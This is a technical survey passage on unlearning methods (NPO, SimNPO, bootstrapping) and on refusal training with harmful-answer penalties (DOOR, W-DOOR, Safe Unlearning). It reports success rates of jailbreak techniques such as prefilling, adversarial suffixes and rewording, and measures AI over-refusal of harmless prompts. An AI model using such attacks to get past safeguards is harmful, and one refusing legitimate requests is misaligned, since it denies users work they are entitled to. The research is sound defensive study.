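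The refusal rate depends on how a training step on one stored refusal changes the many answers that aren't in the data. The human-labelled pairs probably worked because contrasting refusal with compliance pushes all refusals in the same direction, while contrasting two refusals has no such consistent effect. None of these repaired losses distinguishes a harmful unlabelled answer from a harmless one, so a developer who has only pairs of refusals could add an example of compliance as the dispreferred answer, or penalise harmful answers in a separate term.

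## Unlearning with negative preference optimisation, and the rephrasings that remain

In unlearning, developers usually have text to suppress but no preferred answer to replace it, as when a person asks a company to remove their data from a model or a publisher asks it to remove a novel. The forget set is the text to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Researchers judge the unlearned model against one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

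The probability taken from the forgotten text should go to the answers the retrained model would give. If asked about a person it had never read about, that model would make a plausible guess. But retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so developers adjust the existing model, usually with a penalty on the forget set.

### How NPO's push fades

For a given $\beta$, the weight that NPO puts on the gradient ascent update depends only on how far the flagged answer's probability has fallen:

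$$w=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start of training, $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so NPO's gradient is the same size as gradient ascent's. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.67 when the answer is 1,000 times less likely than at the start, to 0.5 at about 59,000 times, and to 0.18 at 10 billion times.

These ratios look more drastic than they are because they apply to whole answers. In a 50-token answer, a ten-billion-fold fall means each token's probability has dropped by about 37% on average. If the drop were even and each token began at 0.98, each would still have a probability of 0.62, so greedy decoding would still produce the answer word for word. Real drops are uneven, but NPO's gradient on a long answer can shrink before the model has stopped giving that answer.

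### Two hundred invented authors

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It has profiles of 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers, all written by GPT-4. The authors are fictitious, so no model could have been trained on them before. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the profiles and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

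The benchmark measures forgetting with a truth ratio, which is the average probability of five false answers to a question divided by the probability of a correct paraphrase, after adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained model. The test's p-value is the forget quality. A value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting, because the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant. A separate utility score combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

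Gradient ascent made the model collapse. Its utility fell quickly to zero, and it began to write gibberish. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply. On the larger tasks, it never reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak came, which would make it hard for a developer to stop training there. With NPO, forget quality rose to a plateau and stayed there.

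On the 5% task, only the NPO methods passed the threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term, which is ordinary likelihood training on the retain set, passed while keeping most of the model's utility. The same version passed at 20% and 30%, but at 50% its forget quality was only about 0.001. With a heavier retain term, it passed at both 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55. For tasks above 10%, the researchers measured forget quality only on the 20 authors in the standard 10% task. The 1% task is easier to pass partly because its two authors supply just 40 questions, and a test on so few can miss sizeable differences.

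The retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell at higher weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. This would bring the model closer to the retrained one, which writes fluent sentences with wrong details. Their sample answers fit that description.

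They also tried supplying a preferred answer. In one set of runs they used DPO to train the model to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer, and in another they trained it directly to give that reply. Both methods tended to make the model claim ignorance of commonsense facts too.

### SimNPO removes the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, a group that included three of NPO's four authors, argued that the reference model biases NPO and limits how well it forgets. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference and uses the average log-probability per token. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

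$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the flagged answer and $\gamma$ is a margin. A positive margin keeps the push going for longer.

With $\gamma=0$, the gradient of the SimNPO loss weights the gradient ascent update by $2g^\beta/(1+g^\beta)$, divided by $|y|$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. NPO starts every flagged answer at a weight of 1, including answers that the model is unlikely to generate. Under SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$, the weight before dividing by length is 0.87 for an answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.9, and 0.006 for one whose tokens have a probability of 0.1. SimNPO therefore concentrates on text that the model is still likely to generate.

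Answer length also affects the two methods differently. If each token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, NPO's weight with $\beta=0.1$ drops to 0.47 for a 20-token answer and to 0.006 for a 100-token answer, while SimNPO's is 0.30 for both before dividing by length. Dividing by length weakens the push on each token of a longer answer, but doesn't make the push fade sooner.

Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO outperformed NPO on the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks. Later experiments by another group were less favourable to SimNPO.

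### The squeezing effect

NPO and SimNPO both leave open which answers should gain the probability. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step on other text, given earlier as a product of two gradients, into three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$$

where $y'$ is the other text and $\eta$ the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training text. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far changing those scores also moves the scores for $y'$, through the weights they share. $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probability, and accounts for the rule that probabilities sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with over-refusal, applies the same decomposition to the first token of an answer.

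For gradient ascent, $\mathcal{G}$ is $-p_v$ for every unflagged token $v$ with probability $p_v$, so the most likely alternatives gain most. The effect is most striking when the flagged token is already unlikely. Suppose a model completes "She writes her books in" with one of four words, and the penalty flags "Malay", which has a probability of 0.01. The table shows the result of applying gradient ascent directly to the four scores, with a step size of 1.

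| Word | Before | Ideal sharing in proportion | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay (flagged) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| English | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.683 | 0.971 |
| Chinese | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.253 | 0.026 |
| French | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.004 |

The probability of "English" rose by 0.37, although "Malay" started with only 0.01. Nearly all of the increase came from "Chinese" and "French", which nobody had flagged. NPO with $\beta=0.1$ wouldn't have prevented this, because its weight would still be 0.60 at the probability "Malay" has after five steps.

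*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text as input, finds the same weakness in DPO. It attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives". These are rejected answers for which the loss is already small, but DPO's built-in weighting often doesn't reduce the gradient enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and defines a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

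### Rephrasings after NPO

The squeezing effect shifts probability towards continuations that are already likely, whatever they mean. In unlearning, these may well be rephrasings, because a model that has learned a fact tends to assign high probability to several ways of stating it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether NPO shifts probability to these rephrasings.

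One TOFU question is which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, and the answer to forget is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model replied, "She mainly writes in English." By the usual metrics, however, it appeared to have forgotten this. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's reply, measured by ROUGE-L, had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. The truth ratio, inverted so that lower values mean more forgetting, had fallen from 0.63 to 0.34.

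A broken model can also score well on these metrics. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero, the best possible score, on all three. In the paper's examples, it answered every question by repeating the word "always", even when asked which city the Acropolis is in.

To find out whether rephrasing was common, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged how close each answer was in meaning to the one to be forgotten. The most likely answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close, but they were closer than the middle group and considerably closer than the retrained model's answers.

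The comparison with the retrained model matters because several of the paper's examples are weak evidence by themselves. One question asks how an author's childhood in Taipei inspired his work, and the paper treats an answer that mentions Taipei as leaked knowledge, although the question supplies the name. A better example is a question about a book similar to *The Town That Drowned*, where the NPO model named *The Village That Vanished*, a title that appears only in the text to be forgotten. The retrained model gives a baseline for what a model could guess or copy from the question, and the NPO model's answers were well above it.

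Li and colleagues also tracked the three groups' log-probabilities during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the log-probability of the most likely group rose at first as that of the flagged answer fell. This gain lasted under NPO but later disappeared under gradient ascent as the model collapsed. This is the most direct evidence that the removed probability went to rephrasings, though it covers only the 10% task on TOFU.

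Zhang and colleagues' samples had shown the opposite pattern, with familiar sentences and wrong facts. They used an older and mostly larger model, and both papers print only a few answers, so we can't tell from the samples alone how often each pattern occurs. We can't tell from the truth ratio either, because it compares only one correct paraphrase per question with false answers written to a common pattern. A model can lower the probability of that paraphrase and still give a short reply such as the one about English.

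### Penalising the model's own confident answers

If the removed probability goes to answers the model already finds likely, a developer could penalise those answers as well. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this, which they call bootstrapping. The token version, BS-T, adds a penalty on the most likely tokens at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}}=\sum_t\Big[(1-\lambda)\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{v\in H_t}q_t(v)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

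The set $H_t$ contains the $k$ most likely tokens, with $k$ between 5 and 50 in the settings tested. The weights $q_t$ are those tokens' current probabilities, rescaled to sum to one and treated as constants.

The sequence version, BS-S, has the model write one to five confident answers to each forget question, then penalises them together with the flagged answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{flagged answers})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{the model's own answers})$$

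where $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. In their experiments the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, so the penalty can follow the probability to new rephrasings. Repeated rounds of Targeted Negative Training have the same purpose, but they need someone to flag the new text each time.

The token version does less than its description suggests. If the $k$ tokens hold a share $S$ of the probability, gradient ascent raises the score of an unflagged token in this set by $\eta p_v$. BS-T multiplies that rise by $1-\lambda/S$, so the score falls only if $\lambda$ is larger than $S$. Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 0.6, but the top tokens of a confident model often hold nearly all the probability. When $S$ is close to 1, the push on the flagged token is also multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and BS-T becomes gradient ascent with a smaller step. BS-T can therefore counter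 squeezing directly only at positions where the model is unsure, unless a developer changes $q_t$ with a temperature setting, which the paper allows.

A similar problem affects the sequence version. If a developer samples answers from the model at their ordinary frequencies and applies gradient ascent to them, the average gradient is exactly zero, because pushing down every answer in proportion to its probability changes nothing. The samples therefore have to include confident answers more often than the model would normally give them. Li and colleagues adjust the sampling temperature, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the version that generates new answers during training.

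They report that the log-probabilities of the flagged answers and of the likely alternatives fell steadily under both methods. The BS-T calculation treats each position separately, but positions share weights, which may explain part of this fall.

### Forgetting scores on TOFU

Li and colleagues compared the methods on three sizes of Llama model and gave each method a retain term. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell is a forgetting score that combines four measures of memorisation, including the probability of a paraphrase. The second is a utility score that combines retained knowledge with fluency. Higher is better for both, but the goal for forgetting is only to match the retrained model's score.

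| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01, 0.74 | 0.01, 0.73 | 0.01, 0.73 |
| Retrained model | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.57, 0.67 | 0.57, 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.31, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.25, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.70 | 0.18, 0.72 |
| BS-T | 0.34, 0.71 | 0.51, 0.67 | 0.57, 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.53, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.71 |

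Bootstrapping's clearest gain is at 5%, where BS-S kept utility at 0.70, compared with 0.57 for NPO, and also forgot more. At 10%, NPO already matched the retrained model's forgetting score, yet the paper's additional examples of rephrasing come from this same model and task. This supports the claim that common metrics miss rephrasings, and it means that BS-S's improvement from 0.57 to 0.58 can't show that the rephrasings have gone.

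Li and colleagues rely on the judge model for that, but its similarity score is hard to interpret. The judge's printed instructions define 5 as an identical meaning and 0 as a completely different one, but also describe 5 as success. In analysing NPO, Li and colleagues take a high score to mean that the old meaning survives, but when they compare BS-T and BS-S with other methods, they treat the higher scores of BS-T and BS-S as better forgetting. Unless they reversed the scale for that comparison, the result counts against their own methods.

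In the sample answers from the 1-billion-parameter model, BS-T replaced "English" with "the Taiwanese dialect", which is fluent but false, much as a retrained model's guess might be. BS-S produced the garbled claim that the author writes in "her commonplace language which hers-been translation agony". When asked whether an author's books are available in languages other than English, the model still answered correctly under both methods that they are, leaving out only the names of the languages. The paper counts this as a success.

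BS-S may garble text because its loss penalises the model's own answers whether or not they contain the fact to be forgotten. Once the model starts giving confident but harmless guesses, the method penalises those too, which shifts probability towards badly formed sentences.

### What the other benchmarks cost

WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and random guessing scores 0.25. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and measured retained knowledge with MMLU, a general test of academic subjects. They tested Llama 2 7B on MUSE, which asks a model to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. The MUSE scores measure how much answers to questions overlap with the correct ones.

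| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | News: forget set | News: retain set | Books: forget set | Books: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Retrained model | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.47 | – | – |
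| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

All the methods brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing, so they differed mainly in how much they damaged other knowledge. NPO and SimNPO each lowered MMLU scores by 14 points, BS-S by 4, and RMU by only 3. RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the hazardous text instead of lowering the probability of particular answers. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on reproducing a stored sentence, so the WMDP results are better evidence than the TOFU scores that the knowledge itself became harder to use.

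On the news articles, NPO and both bootstrapping methods scored close to the retrained model on forgetting but lost 14–17% of the original score on retained knowledge. SimNPO lost less of that score but forgot little.

SimNPO meets the standard set by the retrained model on questions about the books. Both score 0.30, although the retrained model never trained on those books. Li and colleagues describe SimNPO's forgetting as far from complete and praise their own methods for reducing knowledge of the books to zero, but a score of zero means that the model fails on questions it could have partly answered without having read them. SimNPO also kept 87% of the original score on retained knowledge, against 56% for BS-S. It was still somewhat more able than the retrained model to continue passages word for word, scoring 0.22 against 0.14.

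SimNPO's results therefore range from the weakest forgetting on TOFU to the closest match to retraining on the books. This partly contradicts Fan and colleagues' report that it outperformed NPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The two groups tuned the methods separately, which can affect such comparisons considerably.

### Specifying a whole distribution

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) adds the preferred side that NPO lacks, using a next-token distribution instead of a preferred answer. The method compares this distribution with a dispreferred one and builds both from the model's own scores, so a developer needs no replacement text, second model or specialist knowledge of the subject. The paper reports theoretical and experimental support for the method's effectiveness and stability.

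A complete distribution, like the targets in Targeted Negative Training, specifies which tokens should gain probability, so the loss can penalise squeezing at that position. Whether the loss also prevents rephrasings depends on how much probability the distribution gives to the tokens that begin them. Removing only "Hsiao" from the start of the flagged sentence and rescaling the other tokens' probabilities would make "She mainly writes in English" more likely, as in the earlier example of the two insults.

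## Adding a penalty on harmful answers to refusal training

Unlearning usually lacks a preferred answer, but harmful requests have an obvious one, a refusal. A developer can train the model to refuse and add a separate loss term that lowers the probability of harmful answers. Two groups tested this combination with NPO as the penalty. Both also trained models on refusals alone, so comparing the two kinds of model shows how much the penalty adds.

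Most of their tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

### How DPO stops reinforcing refusals

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO teaches refusals poorly because the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in its gradient weakens the push on the refusal too soon. With $\beta=0.5$, the value in their experiments, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the harmful answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, even if the refusal has become no more likely. In a 100-token answer, that drop is only about 10% per token, so the push on the refusal can almost disappear before either answer has changed much.

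They also object that DPO can accidentally raise the probability of answers outside the pair, as in the experiments where refusal training reduced refusals. In their own runs, when a response began with the start of a harmful answer, the DPO model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did.

### The two terms of DOOR

Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), adds ordinary likelihood training on refusals to NPO on harmful answers:

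$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y^s\mid x\oplus y^h_{<k}\big)+\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r_h^\beta\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y^s$ a refusal and $y^h$ a harmful answer, and $r_h$ is the current model's probability of $y^h$ divided by the reference model's. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $y^h_{<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random length. The likelihood term therefore trains the model to refuse even when it appears to have started complying. This matters for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer, because a model trained only on refusals that begin at the first word may continue from there.

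A third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, is likelihood training on helpful answers to ordinary requests. The total is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha=0.2$.

In DOOR, unlike in DPO, the multiplier on the refusal stays constant however wide the gap becomes. Zhao and colleagues also expect DOOR to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because its gradient slightly lowers the scores of all answers, which DPO's doesn't. But this effect comes from the refusal term, so plain refusal training already has it, with a coefficient of 1. Adding NPO in the form given above changes the coefficient to $(1-r_h^\beta)/(1+r_h^\beta)$, which starts at zero and approaches 1 only as the harmful answer becomes rare. The argument therefore supports refusal training over DPO, but not adding the penalty.

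### Extra weight on the words that turn an answer around

The token-weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates the refusal term on the words that matter most for refusing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta\big(y^s_t\mid x\oplus y^h_{<k},\,y^s_{<t}\big)+\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_t\log\big(1+r_{h,t}^\beta\big)\right]$$

where $r_{h,t}$ is the corresponding ratio for token $t$ of the harmful answer. The weights $w_t$ come from comparing a safer model $\pi^*$ with the reference model:

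$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y^s_t\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t\mid\cdot)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where the dot stands for the text before the token. For $\pi^*$, the researchers use a model trained with DPO, so the method they criticise still helps to choose the tokens. In the main results $\tau=5$. A token that is 100 times more likely under the DPO model then has a weight of 2.5, and one that is 100 times less likely has a weight of 0.4. After a harmful opening, words such as "cannot" received high weights. Without such openings in the training data, most of the weight went to words with little bearing on the refusal.

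The formula also differs from DOOR's in applying NPO to each token separately. Suppose every token in a 100-token harmful answer has lost 10% of its probability. With $\beta=0.5$, NPO has a weight of only 0.01 when applied to the whole answer, but 0.97 when applied to each token. This may explain why W-DOOR was much better than DOOR at suppressing the later parts of harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues instead credit the token weights, arguing that low weights keep the refusal term from reinforcing unimportant words that also appear in harmful answers. But robustness barely changed when they varied $\tau$, the reference model or the formula for the weights, which suggests that the exact weights were not crucial.

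### How much the penalty added to DOOR

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which their developers had already tuned to refuse harmful requests. Training consisted of ten passes through 400 ordinary instructions and 400 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. Each harmful request came with a refusal and a harmful answer.

The prefilling tests used requests held back from one of those benchmarks. The suffix and prompt-search attacks used HarmBench, a separate set of 400 harmful behaviours, and the multi-turn attacks used about 100 conversations that gradually became harmful. HellaSwag tests commonsense reasoning. Refusal training here includes harmful openings but no NPO, so comparing it with DOOR isolates the penalty's effect.

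| Model and training | Prefilling attacks | Adversarial suffixes | Automated prompt search | Multi-turn attacks | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B:** original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| Refusal training only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
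| **Gemma-2-2B:** original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| Refusal training only | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 50.4% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% | 50.7% |

Refusal training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the success rate of prefilling attacks. On Llama, it cut the rate by 48 points, and the penalty cut it by less than 2 more. The penalty had a larger effect on HarmBench, whose requests were not in the training data. There it lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes by 5 points on both models, which on Gemma was more than refusal training had achieved. The penalty made no consistent difference in multi-turn conversations, where refusal training and DOOR differed by only a couple of conversations in either direction.

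Neither term damaged commonsense reasoning much, whereas DPO lowered Gemma's score by almost 6 points. Plain gradient ascent on the harmful answers greatly reduced general ability, so it was important here too that NPO's gradient shrinks as those answers become less likely.

The suffixes and automated prompts came from searches against the original models, so the results measure resistance to transferred attacks. Attacks found by searching against the trained model might succeed more often. A rival method that alters the model's internal representations beat W-DOOR on three of the four attacks on Llama. Against it, suffixes succeeded 4.5% of the time, prompt search 0% and multi-turn attacks 21.3%. It was much weaker against prefilling, which succeeded 33.8% of the time. Its developers had trained it on HarmBench-style data, which gave it an advantage on two of those tests.

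W-DOOR did less well in a later test. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B with W-DOOR, using the published settings, and tried ten ways of rewording harmful requests. The rewordings' success rate fell only from 41.6% to 35.4%. They also found that W-DOOR and comparable defences still depend on few of the model's components, which leaves them vulnerable to anyone who can alter the model directly.

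### Safe Unlearning and the ripple effect

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, but attackers can disguise a question in countless ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, reasoned that the disguised versions all seek much the same answers, so penalising those answers should still work when the model fails to recognise the question. They found that penalising harmful answers to some questions also made harmful answers to questions outside the training data less likely. They call this the ripple effect, and later retitled the paper *From Theft to Bomb-Making* after it.

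Their loss has the same ingredients as DOOR, without the harmful openings:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strengths of the refusal term and the penalty. The main experiments used 100 harmful questions, each with one refusal and five varied harmful answers, plus 500 ordinary questions. No jailbreak appeared in training. The models were Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with weak safety training.

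The researchers then put each trained question, and each of 317 new ones from two other collections, inside 20 different jailbreak prompts. The table gives the attack success rates. In the "any version" column, a question counts as a failure if the model gave an unsafe answer to the plain question or to any of its 20 jailbreak versions. The last column measures general helpfulness as the percentage of ordinary requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

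| Model and training | Trained questions | New set of 100 | New set of 217 | New set of 100, any version | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B:** original | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.0% | 100% | 58% |
| Refusal training only | 57.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 100% | 68% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 87% | 69% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.4% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 45% | 68% |
| **Mistral-7B:** original | 76.7% | 79.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 94% |
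| Refusal training only | 28.9% | 38.5% | 34.6% | 100% | 90% |
| DPO | 9.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 88% | 88% |
| Safe Unlearning | 2.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 70% | 90% |

The penalty transferred almost completely to new questions on average. Training on just 20 questions gave most of the benefit, reducing Vicuna's success rate on the first new set to 7.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers used about 100,000 safety examples, had a rate of 38.0% on the same set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Llama's reinforcement learning rarely penalised harmful answers, because by that stage the model seldom wrote any.

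The worst-case results are much less reassuring. Vicuna still gave an unsafe answer to 45% of the new questions in at least one of the 21 versions, and Mistral did so for 70%. The researchers say many of these answers only agreed to help and gave no details, so the share with usable content was probably lower.

In Safe Unlearning, adding the penalty to refusal training cut the attack success rate on the first new set by 64 points for Vicuna and 32 for Mistral, compared with at most 5 points in DOOR. The refusal training probably explains the difference, since DOOR's refusal term already covers answers that begin with harmful text, while Safe Unlearning's covers only plain questions.

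Further tests on three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, support this explanation. Refusal training on plain questions left the success rate of prefilling attacks at 76–91%, slightly above the original models' rates, and adding the penalty brought it to zero. General knowledge scores changed by half a point or less. Training on harmful openings and penalising harmful answers seem to be partly interchangeable defences against prefilling, so a developer who already uses one would probably gain less from adding the other.

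### Lost knowledge or broader refusal

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to what harmful answers have in common. Different crimes can involve the same steps, such as using false identity documents, and harmful answers often begin with the same cheerful phrases. In the researchers' plot of the model's internal representations, disguised questions lay far from their plain versions, but harmful answers to different questions lay close together and apart from harmless answers. In terms of the gradient product introduced earlier, a training step against one harmful answer should then make many others less likely.

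They describe the result as removing harmful knowledge. The attack success rate would also fall if the model had only learned to refuse more readily, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence.

On the first new set, the perplexity of harmful answers under Vicuna rose from 3.4 to about 110,000, while refusal training alone raised it only to 3.8. The rise to 110,000 means that a typical token's probability fell from about 0.3 to 0.00001. The model is given the harmful answer word by word during the measurement, so a refusal that affected only the first word couldn't produce such a rise. But a model that was likely to break off and apologise at every point in a harmful answer would also give each harmful word a tiny probability, even if it retained the facts. In the paper's examples, the trained model does repeat "I'm sorry, I can't assist" several times in a row.

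The probabilities of single words support this second interpretation. The probability of starting an answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to almost zero when someone asked how to sabotage a laboratory, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 when someone asked about business etiquette in Japan. The model still used the phrase in harmless answers but had stopped using it to introduce harmful ones.

The researchers also wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on related knowledge, such as how cash machines work and what legal uses a VPN has. After training, Llama-3.1-8B still gave useful answers to 97 of them, and a newer version of Mistral to 99. These results show that the models had not lost the whole subject, but not whether they kept the dangerous details. A better test would be to ask the models multiple-choice questions about those details, as WMDP does, or to retrain them briefly on other data and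 see whether the harmful answers return.

Adding the penalty reduced refusals of harmless questions compared with refusal training alone, so the results also don't fit the explanation that the model learned to refuse everything that sounds dangerous. The model seems to have learned to recognise a harmful answer in many contexts and stop, but it may still have much of the knowledge needed to write one.

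Despite the penalty, one automated attack still succeeded fairly often. When the researchers examined the successful attacks, they found that the penalty worked less well on requests with many possible harmful answers, such as a request for a persuasive article that plays down a historical atrocity. Two such articles may share hardly any arguments, unlike two sets of bomb-making instructions, which share most of their steps.

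The researchers then attacked the trained Llama-3.1-8B with 240 questions from 16 risk categories and found two more weaknesses. The first involves implicit harms, such as sorting people's profiles in a way that discriminates by nationality. The second involves harms that depend on context or policy, such as a dating script for young adults, which some policies would allow and others wouldn't.

This pattern fits the idea that transfer depends on shared content. It also fits a model that stops only when an answer is recognisably harmful, since answers whose harm is implicit or depends on context often look harmless.

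In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) retested Safe Unlearning on two Llama models with stronger safety training. It reduced the success rate of a large mixture of jailbreaks from 21.2% to 13.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 16.4% to 15.7% for Llama-3-8B. They argue that attacks can still reach harmful content through parts of the network that unlearning left intact. That would also explain why at least one disguise works for so many questions even when the average success rate is low.

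### Over-refusal with and without the penalty

Refusing harmless requests is the main drawback of safety training. Researchers usually measure it with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python program. Each row below gives the percentage of these prompts that a model refused.

| Source | Model | Before training | Refusal training only | With NPO added |
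|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 8.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 3.6% | 26.4% | 19.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 42.2% | 40.0% | 40.7% |

In the Safe Unlearning experiments, the refusal examples caused the over-refusal, and the penalty reduced it by 6 or 7 points, possibly because refusal training ties refusals to features of the question, where alarming words mislead the model, while the penalty depends on the content of the answer. In the DOOR experiments, the penalty made almost no difference to the over-refusal rate, and W-DOOR increased it to 44.0% on both models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the openings in their training data were too short to be harmful, so the model also learned to break off harmless answers.

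The high starting rates in their rows may be inflated. They report using 350 safe prompts, more than XSTest contains, so their set may include unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found a rate of only 2% for the original Gemma-2-2B on 100 harmless prompts. W-DOOR raised it to 9%, a much larger relative increase than its developers had reported.

Refusal training can cause heavy over-refusal even without a penalty on harmful answers and when refusals are a small part of the data. In *DualOptim+*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) took a Llama-3-8B model that had become less safe after training on general instructions and trained it further on 2,000 safety examples mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 46% to 96–98%, and average scores on general benchmarks rose slightly. But the share of XSTest prompts the model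 refused also rose, from 0.4% to 28–30%.

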